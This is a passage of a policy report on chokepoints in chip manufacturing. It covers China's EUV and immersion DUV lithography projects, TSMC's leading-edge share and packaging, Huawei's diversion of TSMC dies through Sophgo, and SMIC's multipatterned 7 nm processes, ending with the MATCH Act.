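The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. On either schedule, China would move much faster than ASML, which built its first working prototype in 2001 and spent billions of euros on research before the first commercial chips came in 2019.

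Commercial production also comes later than the first working chips. In 2008 AMD and IBM made a test chip with one layer printed on an ASML research machine, and the industry took another 11 years to reach commercial production. If China makes its first working chips in 2030 and then moves twice as fast, it will reach commercial production in about 2035. The doubled speed is a guess, but it is reasonable to expect some gain because China can copy a working design, whereas ASML had to find out whether EUV could work at all. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "technically feasible" and the only question was when.

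Since then, the main public news has been about one component. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the company claimed that 90% of the parts were Chinese, and mass production is still three to five years away. ASML's production machines have had sources of around 250 watts or more since the late 2010s, so Langdao's prototype has about 6% of the power of an ASML source from that time. Langdao's product page lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but a chip factory would need a source that runs for months. EconoTimes, in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, could not confirm that the page describes the model on display.

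South Korean experts do not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within ten years, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026). Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. That motive does not explain the Shenzhen project, which China kept secret. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told reporters in October that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but the low power of Langdao's light source is consistent with his assessment.

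ASML's machines are still improving. Intel has begun using High NA machines to produce some processors in volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026) reports that a standard model due in 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If China had a machine in 2035 that matched ASML's 2019 product, its factories could make much better chips than they can now, but they would still be well behind TSMC.

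### The dispute of June 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's leaders in Washington and accused the company of letting an EUV machine, or components designed for one, reach China, according to Silicon Canals' summary of Bloomberg and Reuters reports. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any component specially designed for one, to China. It circulated a document listing the locations of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 taken out of service, none of them in China.

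Senior officials then narrowed the claim to components and special transport equipment. They declined to show ASML their evidence, saying it came from intelligence. ASML has therefore provided the only detailed evidence, and it has an interest in the answer.

It is hard to believe that anyone smuggled a complete machine, which weighs about 180 tons, travels in roughly 250 crates and takes months to install. ASML's remote monitoring reportedly detects when a machine loses its connection, and customers cannot move one without the company's help. Acquiring parts is more plausible. ASML's denial covers its own shipments, so it would still be true if a broker had resold parts from an old machine or bought them from one of ASML's suppliers. Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen team got its components in these ways.

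A complete machine would also matter far more than a few stolen components. If it exposed 230 wafers an hour for half the hours in a year, and each wafer needed 20 EUV layers, it could print all the EUV layers for about 50,000 wafers a year. At sixty large dies per wafer, that would be three million dies before losses to defects, enough for a large AI industry. But the owner would have to keep the machine running without ASML's engineers or spare parts. The stolen components would produce no chips, although they could save the Shenzhen team time.

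### China's immersion DUV machines

In July 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei that began testing a prototype in 2025. The intended buyers include SMIC and the memory maker CXMT.

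There is no evidence yet that the machines work in production. Reuters' source expected further testing and said the machine was far from equal to ASML's. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, which had entered validation for 28 nm chips. In validation, a chipmaker runs test wafers through a new machine to check whether it is accurate and reliable enough for products. Neither report describes a factory using an Aishengna machine to make chips for sale. Ahn Jin-ho told Jo that China had announced a similar machine some years earlier and that no news of its use in mass production had followed.

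A machine that can make 28 nm chips may still be unsuitable for AI chips. Most layers of a 28 nm chip need only one exposure, but at 7 nm a factory without EUV has to use multipatterning for the densest layers, and the machine must place each exposure within a few nanometers of the previous one on every wafer. ASML spent two decades improving the output and reliability of its DUV machines, according to Sterling. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts Chinese suppliers' share of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography at less than 1%, so a factory with Chinese machines would probably still depend on Japanese resist.

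Aishengna's five machines in 2026 compare with about 130 from ASML. If both companies meet their plans, the figures for 2027 will be 20 and about 170. But ASML's total covers the whole world, and China only has to replace the machines it buys itself. Chinese customers bought around 80 of ASML's 131 immersion machines in 2025, assuming their share of those was the same as their share of all ASML's sales outside EUV. Twenty Chinese machines would then replace a quarter of a year's imports if each did as much work as an ASML machine, which they almost certainly will not at first. ASML wants the immersion machines it delivers in 2027 to process 330 wafers an hour, and Aishengna has not published a speed for its machines.

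Chinese chipmakers may buy the machines anyway. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the chipmakers already doubt whether they can rely on Dutch technology, and that for them "it may be this or nothing."

### EUV and DUV against the four tests

EUV passes the share test because ASML makes every EUV machine on the market. Three American startups are working on technology that could challenge parts of ASML's position, but their success would not help China. One of them, xLight, is developing a new kind of light source that it wants to fit into ASML's machines. In December 2025, the US Commerce Department agreed to invest $150 million in the company.

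ASML's EUV machines also largely pass the test for substitutes, because no other company has an EUV machine that can make chips. But SMIC makes 7 nm chips with imported DUV machines, so lacking EUV makes China's advanced chips more expensive and limits their quality without stopping production.

Joint action is easier for EUV than for any other part of the chain because governments have only one seller to control. The Netherlands has refused to allow EUV exports to China for seven years, and Germany and the United States have authority over the mirrors, the laser and the light source. The weak point is the trade in used parts, which involves brokers, auction houses and suppliers in several countries. China also has some ability to retaliate because, according to TrendForce, ASML depends on Chinese rare earths for critical components.

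The Shenzhen project could make working chips in 2030 and reach commercial production some years later, according to the most optimistic account from inside it. EUV will therefore probably remain a chokepoint into the early 2030s, long enough to preserve a lead during the next few years of AI development.

DUV passes the share test for now. Walsh (2026) notes in *China's entry to silicon lithography shakes up chip manufacturing* that ASML dominates the market and that the other established makers, Nikon and Canon, are both in Japan. An effective ban would need the cooperation of both the Dutch and Japanese governments.

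DUV controls do not meet the condition of joint action, because the allied governments still let ASML sell immersion machines to China. The MATCH Act would end those sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a large business in China to protect, but it might lose less revenue than its sales there suggest. Analysts at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot estimate that a broad ban would reduce ASML's revenue by roughly 5%, according to Silicon Canals, although China accounts for about 20% of it. Other customers are waiting for machines and could presumably buy many of those that China would have bought.

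Whether export controls pass the tests for substitutes and time depends on what the allies withhold. Chinese factories already own many of ASML's immersion machines, which can run for well over a decade if maintained. A ban on new sales would slow the growth of China's chip production but leave its current output intact. A ban on spare parts and servicing would also threaten the existing machines, and five or even twenty domestic machines could not replace them. Aishengna would need several years of making more and better machines to close that gap. Until the allies impose a ban, Chinese chipmakers can keep importing machines from ASML in the meantime.

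## TSMC's leading-edge fabrication and chip packaging

A Chinese company that cannot get good enough chips at home can try to order them from a foreign foundry, which for the most advanced chips is nearly always TSMC. American rules have barred Huawei from doing this since 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made about 2.9 million dies that ended up with Huawei.

### TSMC's share of advanced chips

Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the world's foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC. These figures include cheap chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's lead in the chips that matter for AI. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October earnings call that 8% of its wafer revenue came from 2 nm chips, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm. Those three generations account for roughly half of all foundry revenue. Even if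 everything Samsung's foundry sold were equally advanced, TSMC would have almost 90% of the revenue at 5 nm and below. Its real share is probably higher, because Samsung also makes many older chips. The estimate leaves out Intel, which mainly manufactures its own processors.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source and is too old to show the current share.

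TSMC makes nearly all large AI accelerators designed outside China. It makes them for Nvidia, which has more than 85% of the market. It also supplies AMD and Broadcom, which Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, names as other big sources of demand for advanced AI chips.

TSMC cannot make enough of these chips to meet demand. Its 3 nm factories are full, and it is building more in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan that should start production in 2027 and 2028. It expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. Like ASML, it currently loses little by turning away Chinese customers.

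### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), 2 nm-class processors from Samsung (for phones) and Intel (for laptops) went on sale in the first quarter of 2026, about half a year before the first product with a TSMC 2 nm chip.

Neither Samsung nor Intel can yet replace TSMC for accelerators. In May the news service Focus Taiwan put Samsung's 2 nm yield at around 55%. If that figure is for a phone chip of about one square centimeter and defects occur at random, fewer than 1% of eight-square-centimeter accelerator dies would be free of defects. Designers rescue many flawed accelerators by switching off the damaged parts, but a factory with that many defects would still be a poor choice for making them. Counterpoint Research also considers better yield the key to Samsung winning orders for advanced chips. Intel has few outside customers for its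 newest process. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, has been building a 2 nm factory in Hokkaido and has aimed for mass production in 2027.

If these companies succeed, TSMC's share will fall, but China will not gain a supplier. All of them depend on ASML's EUV machines and on American equipment, so the same controls apply to their chips. Their EUV factories are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Europe. The concentration condition depends on the coalition's share, which stays the same when a customer moves from TSMC to Samsung.

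Some allied chipmakers also own factories in China, none of which has EUV. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to let companies that lost their standing permissions keep running these factories, but not expand or upgrade them (*Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in China*, 2025).

### What a denser process is worth

N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, fits about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is roughly twice the density of SMIC's best process in mass production.

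A designer can use the extra density to build a bigger circuit. An 800-square-millimeter die has room for up to 179 billion transistors on N3P, and half as many on a process half as dense. The designer can instead keep the same circuit and halve the size of the die. At one random defect per ten square centimeters, halving an 800-square-millimeter die raises the number of working chips per wafer from about 27 to 80, because more dies fit and a larger share of them work. Doubling the density therefore roughly triples the output of each wafer if both factories have the same defect rate.

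Smaller transistors also need less charge to switch, and signals travel shorter distances between them, so a chip can run faster or use less power. However, each new process now brings only a modest gain. TSMC (2025) advertises its A14 process as up to 15% faster than N2, its first 2 nm process, at the same power, or as using up to 30% less power at the same speed. With the 30% saving, a data center with a fixed electricity supply could run up to 43% more of the same logic, although memory and networking also use power and would reduce the benefit.

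| TSMC process | Volume production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | First 2 nm process |
| A16 | Late 2026 or 2027 | 1.6 nm class |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 15% faster than N2, or up to 30% less power |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% smaller chip area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | Power supplied from the back of the chip |

Reports differ on A16's timing. In spring 2026 a TSMC vice president said it was on track for the second half of the year, according to Focus Taiwan, while TrendForce reported a delay to 2027. TSMC is the most experienced company in the industry and has access to every machine it wants, yet its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026).

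Nvidia does not use TSMC's newest process right away. The B300 is still on a 5 nm-family process, and Rubin uses 3 nm although TSMC already sells 2 nm chips. A Chinese rival would therefore not need 2 nm to match the accelerators on sale today. But Nvidia continues to adopt newer processes, and Epoch AI expects the Feynman generation to use TSMC's A16 process in 2028, with logic dies stacked on top of each other.

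### Advanced packaging

A company with a weaker process can make up some of the difference by putting more silicon in each package. TSMC's packaging method is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer usually made of silicon. The interposer's thousands of short, closely packed copper wires carry far more data between logic and memory than a circuit board could. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

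TSMC measures these packages in reticles, each the area of the largest possible single die (about 858 square millimeters). The trade publication Design & Reuse reports yields above 98% for 5.5-reticle packages, which entered mass production in 2026. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, about the area of a compact disc. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*, it will hold about ten compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

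Both packaging capacity and the supply of dies have limited the supply of accelerators. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS packaging to 125,000 wafers a month, and some orders have gone to other companies. Larger packages use up this capacity faster. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 14 packages the size of 5.5 reticles, or five the size of 14 reticles. Fewer fit in practice because the packages are rectangular and the wafer is round. TSMC is developing a version that uses rectangular panels instead of wafers. Intel has its own packaging method, EMIB-T, with a reported yield of about 90%.

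Advanced packaging is a weaker chokepoint than TSMC's share of about 90% suggests. Akimitsu uses that share to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 8,100, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. But the share refers to CoWoS, TSMC's own method, and Chinese companies have substitutes. The wires on an interposer are much wider than those on a logic die, so older, non-EUV lithography machines can print them. China also has some of the world's largest contract packaging companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that two of them, JCET and Tongfu, are building capacity to stack memory dies into HBM.

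Huawei already puts two logic dies in each of its accelerators. It plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Huawei's later plan to stack logic dies would also depend on Chinese packaging.

The difficulty is yield, because one bad connection can ruin everything in the package. If each of ten parts has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 90% of packages work. At 95%, only 60% do. With thirty parts, as in TSMC's 2028 design, those figures fall to 74% and 21%. Chinese packagers can probably follow TSMC toward larger packages, but they will waste more scarce dies and memory in doing so. Packaging therefore passes the share test but fails the test for substitutes.

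### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

Because China has its own packaging industry, smugglers can supply bare logic dies instead of finished accelerators if the buyer can find memory to go with them.

In 2023 and 2024 Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). The dies went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count more than 2.9 million of them, enough for about 1.4 million of Huawei's two-die 910C accelerators before losses, and say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. The committee's dollar figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent evidence for the die count. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

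TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out who made them and how, exposed the diversion in October 2024 when it identified a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend processors. A year later it examined the Ascend 910C and found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as the TSMC logic, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

TSMC's dominance made the failure more damaging. If twenty foundries could make such dies, a government would have to stop Huawei at all twenty, but a front company that fooled one foundry would get only what that foundry could produce. Sophgo had to fool only TSMC, which had more advanced capacity than any other foundry and could fill the order without noticing its size. TSMC earned about $500 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so two years of Sophgo's orders amount to one day of its current revenue. A control on a single supplier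 can therefore fail badly even if that supplier refuses almost every prohibited sale.

Concentration also made the leak easier to trace and stop, because very few companies could have made the die and the Commerce Department could tighten the rules for all of them at once. The department added Sophgo and 15 other companies to its Entity List of restricted buyers in January 2025. TSMC has cut ties with other customers over similar concerns, and it still faced a possible $1 billion penalty when the committee wrote in August 2026. The penalty would be twice the value of the orders but only two days of TSMC's revenue.

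### The foundry due-diligence rule

Before 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had published a list of warning signs, which included a product having both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that saw this combination had to investigate before shipping.

Huawei's dies could easily have been below that threshold. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. Epoch AI puts the area of each 910C logic die at about 665 square millimeters, so at the A100's density each would have about 44 billion transistors. A bare die also has no HBM attached.

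The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the control thresholds. It gives other reasons why foundries missed such chips. Customers lied about performance. Performance is hard to judge even from the design file, which some contracts prevented the foundry from studying. When another company did the packaging, the foundry might never see the finished product.

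The new rule, issued in January 2025, reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip they make at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip that needs a license, wherever it is going. A foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved list or meets the criteria for an authorized designer, or if an approved company packages the chip and its transistor count can be verified. These checks rely on facts that are harder to fake than a customer's description, because the foundry knows which process it used and the packaging company can see how many dies go into the product.

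The rule's legal force became uncertain within months. Its worldwide license requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that rule. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that this had created a "foundry loophole" and that the Bureau's guidance of May and June 2026 had left it open. In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, similarly asked the Bureau either to confirm that the requirement still applied or to write it into a separate rule. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, so the immediate danger was that a less careful foundry could use the ambiguity as a defense.

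Some diversion may have continued anyway. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips from TSMC, and that it had also obtained server processors made on a 5 nm process. This is weaker evidence than the 2024 teardown, and some of the chips may come from orders Huawei's intermediaries placed before the new rule.

Other Chinese companies can still use TSMC legally. The phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo have processors made there, and Patel and colleagues point out that this leaves more of SMIC's advanced capacity free for AI chips.

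## SMIC's 7-nanometer production without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has shipped 7 nm chips since 2022 without an EUV machine. Its newest process fits slightly more transistors into a square millimeter than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers. SMIC does this by multipatterning on imported DUV machines, which takes more machine time and ruins more chips.

### How multipatterning works

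Engineers describe how tightly a layer is packed by its pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. The pitch is twice the half-pitch in the resolution formula, half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA. A factory that tunes its masks and illumination for one particular pattern can lower k₁ from the usual 0.3 to about 0.28. An immersion DUV machine, with 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35, can then print a half-pitch of

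0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40 nm

so its lines repeat every 80 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe how their team at SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor from SMIC. Three of its wiring layers had pitches of 80–82 nm, almost exactly at this limit. The layers below them are finer, so a single DUV exposure cannot print them.

The simplest remedy is double exposure. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart, etches them into a hard film, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints a second set midway between the first, so that the lines are 40 nm apart. This takes a second mask and a second round of lithography and etching, and the new lines have to land exactly in the middle. If the lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide, a 3 nm alignment error leaves gaps of 17 and 23 nm.

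Self-aligned double patterning avoids that alignment problem by using a deposited film to position the lines:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims each one to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing along both sides of every mandrel. These thin walls are called spacers.
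4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers remain for each one, so the pitch is now 40 nm.

Factories can control the thickness of a film more precisely than the alignment of two exposures. But a mandrel that comes out 2 nm too wide leaves a 22 nm gap with 19 nm gaps on either side. The spacers also wrap around the ends of each mandrel and form closed loops, so the factory needs at least one more mask to cut them into separate lines.

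Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Each printed line becomes four, so an 80 nm pitch could in principle shrink to 20 nm. Errors from the first round carry over into the second, and the closer lines are harder to cut.

| Method | Smallest pitch | Added work | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | None | Blurred or uneven lines |
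| Double exposure | 40 nm | A second mask, exposure and etch | The second set of lines is off-center |
| Self-aligned double patterning | 40 nm | Film deposition, extra etches and a cut mask | Wide and narrow gaps alternate |
| Self-aligned quadruple patterning | 20 nm | Two rounds of deposition and etching, usually with more cut masks | Errors from both rounds add up |

The finest wiring in SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm. To make it with double patterning, SMIC would have to print lines 65 nm apart, but immersion machines can't print a pitch below 71.5 nm, even at the theoretical minimum k₁ of 0.25. Quadruple patterning can start from lines 130 nm apart, which are easy to print. Ahmad and Wagner found that the wires on this layer vary slightly in width, from 21.5 to 24 nm, as they would expect from quadruple patterning. They concluded that SMIC also uses it for the transistors'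 fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, which are about 32 nm apart.

An EUV machine could print the same 32.5 nm pitch in one exposure. If multipatterning adds 40 steps and each ruins half a percent of the dies, 18% of the dies are lost.

### SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3 processes

SMIC calls its three generations of 7 nm technology N+1, N+2 and N+3. It was shipping N+1 chips by 2022. N+2 followed in late 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor. With that chip, Huawei returned to making its own flagship processors after losing access to TSMC. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, then moved to N+3 for the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 phones.

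Analysts had disagreed about whether the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the chip's process as an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, with transistors packed much less densely than in TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the full sequence of manufacturing steps and masks.

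SemiAnalysis published its own teardown in June 2026. For comparison, it took apart a MediaTek processor for cheap phones, made on TSMC's N6. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. Gate pitch is the distance between neighboring transistors' gates.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
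|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6. Some of the gain comes from finer lines and some from layout. For example, SMIC saves space by putting each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's, which gives better control of the current but makes them harder to manufacture.

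The gap to 5 nm is larger. Ahmad and Wagner put the density equivalent to TSMC's N5 at about 138 million transistors per square millimeter, and N+3 falls roughly 18% short of that. Huawei was among N5's first customers in 2020 but lost access to it. Five years later, Huawei's best domestically made phone processor still used a less dense process.

N+3's 32.5 nm wiring is finer than the 36 nm wiring in laptop processors made on Intel's much newer 18A process. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* explains why this is a poor guide to which process is better. Intel's process has higher overall density and uses much less energy for the same work. It also supplies power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

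The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phone processors of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt, which is more than five times as much for the same energy.

SMIC is responsible for only part of that gap. Apple's M1 core, made on TSMC's N5 in 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design, and its clock speed, which depends more on the manufacturing process, is about 16% higher. AI accelerators consist largely of identical arithmetic units, so the density and energy use of SMIC's process probably explain more of their disadvantage than of a phone processor's.

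### Yield and die size

A process that works for phones can still be a poor one for accelerators because their dies are much larger. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. Suppose 70% of dies work at 137 square millimeters, about the size of the Kirin 9030. Then D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 = 0.26. At 400 square millimeters, the yield is exp(−4 × 0.26), or about 35%.

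SMIC does not publish its yields, so the table also shows a worse and a better case.

| Yield at 137 mm² | At 400 mm² | At 665 mm² | At 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |

Huawei cut the area of each logic die from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters when it moved from the Ascend 910C, which used many TSMC dies, to the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. In the 70% case, the smaller die gives SMIC about 3.3 times as many working dies per wafer, because more dies fit and the share without defects doubles.

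The formula is only an approximation. Defects often cluster, which spares more of the large dies than the formula predicts, and Huawei can sell some damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off. But a badly aligned exposure can ruin a whole wafer, and multipatterning creates more chances for this to happen. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described SMIC's 7 nm yields as poor and blamed immature technology, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies, but they expected yields to improve.

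### Cost and capacity

Low yields make each working die more expensive, but accelerators sell for so much that Huawei can absorb the cost. If a finished wafer costs SMIC $15,000 and holds 120 dies of 400 square millimeters, a 35% yield gives 42 working dies at about $360 each. The two dies in an accelerator then cost around $700. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory. Even if the wafer cost twice as much, the logic dies would account for only 7% of that price.

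Capacity matters more than cost, because a wasted wafer is one that SMIC can't use for something else. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative forecast of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below:

- 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025
- 60,000 in 2026
- 80,000 in 2027

At 42 working dies per wafer, a million accelerators with two dies each would take about 48,000 wafers, or 4,000 a month. That is 7% of the capacity forecast for 2026, or about 17% in the worst case in the yield table. SMIC could therefore make the logic dies for several million accelerators a year if it made fewer phone chips and other products. The shortage of HBM is a tighter limit on Huawei's output.

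SMIC is no longer the only Chinese company with this technology. At the government's direction, it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Huawei is building its own factories. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and became the fourth-largest buyer in the world. SiCarrier, an equipment company that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion.

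Patel and colleagues cite reports that factories they believe belong to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That projection dates from when Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume production in China. A new factory usually needs years to reach good yields, but Huawei may get there sooner because it is working on the process with SMIC. As the technology spreads, export controls on SMIC alone would no longer be enough.

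### What SMIC still imports

All of these factories depend on foreign equipment. China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, according to a House Select Committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. That was 39% of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, though much of the equipment went to factories that make older chips.

ASML's immersion machines are the hardest to replace. Patel and colleagues point out that the NXT:1980, one of the models still allowed into China in 2025, can make 7 nm chips and probably denser ones if the buyer accepts the expense. ASML could deliver it even to some SMIC factories.

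By a rough calculation, advanced chips require few immersion machines. If each wafer passes through a machine 60 times, and a machine averages 150 wafers an hour over the year, including downtime, one machine can handle about 1,800 finished wafers a month. SMIC would need 33 machines to produce 60,000 wafers a month, fewer than half of the roughly 80 that Chinese customers bought in 2025. Two or three machines could process the wafers for a million accelerators. The number of machines required could easily be twice as high, but China would still own far more than its AI chips need.

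SMIC also uses American etching, deposition and inspection tools, along with Japanese ones from Tokyo Electron. When the United States announced new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often followed six months later or not at all, and SMIC and other Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile years' worth of equipment. Some parts in these tools come from countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland, where the vacuum-equipment maker VAT Group is based.

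Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Both keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

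ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop running if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. Most of the engineers who service the equipment in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them. SMIC's history supports that doubt, since it introduced both N+2 and N+3 after October 2022, when the United States barred American companies from servicing its advanced factories.

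Spare parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and replacements come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorized sellers already sell copied parts. Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they couldn't quickly replace all the foreign machines. The few Chinese-made lithography machines are still in testing.

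If ASML stopped supporting its machines in China, Chinese companies could take parts from some machines to keep others running, and reserve the best ones for AI chips. They own enough machines to do this for some time. But multipatterning needs very accurate alignment, so a poorly maintained machine may become too inaccurate for 7 nm chips while still being able to make 28 nm ones. The main uncertainty about a servicing ban is how many machines would remain accurate enough for 7 nm production, and for how long.

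### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close several of these gaps. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Rep. Baumgartner's office, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. It would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Because the bill names these companies and covers their subsidiaries, a supplier could not avoid the rules by claiming a particular factory makes only older chips.

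The bill would also write existing controls into law, so a president could no longer remove them in a trade deal. If the Netherlands and Japan had not adopted equivalent rules within the 150 days allowed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to Dutch and Japanese equipment.

Congress has already weakened the proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that lawmakers dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Lawmakers kept the nationwide restriction on immersion machines in the first round of changes, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22.

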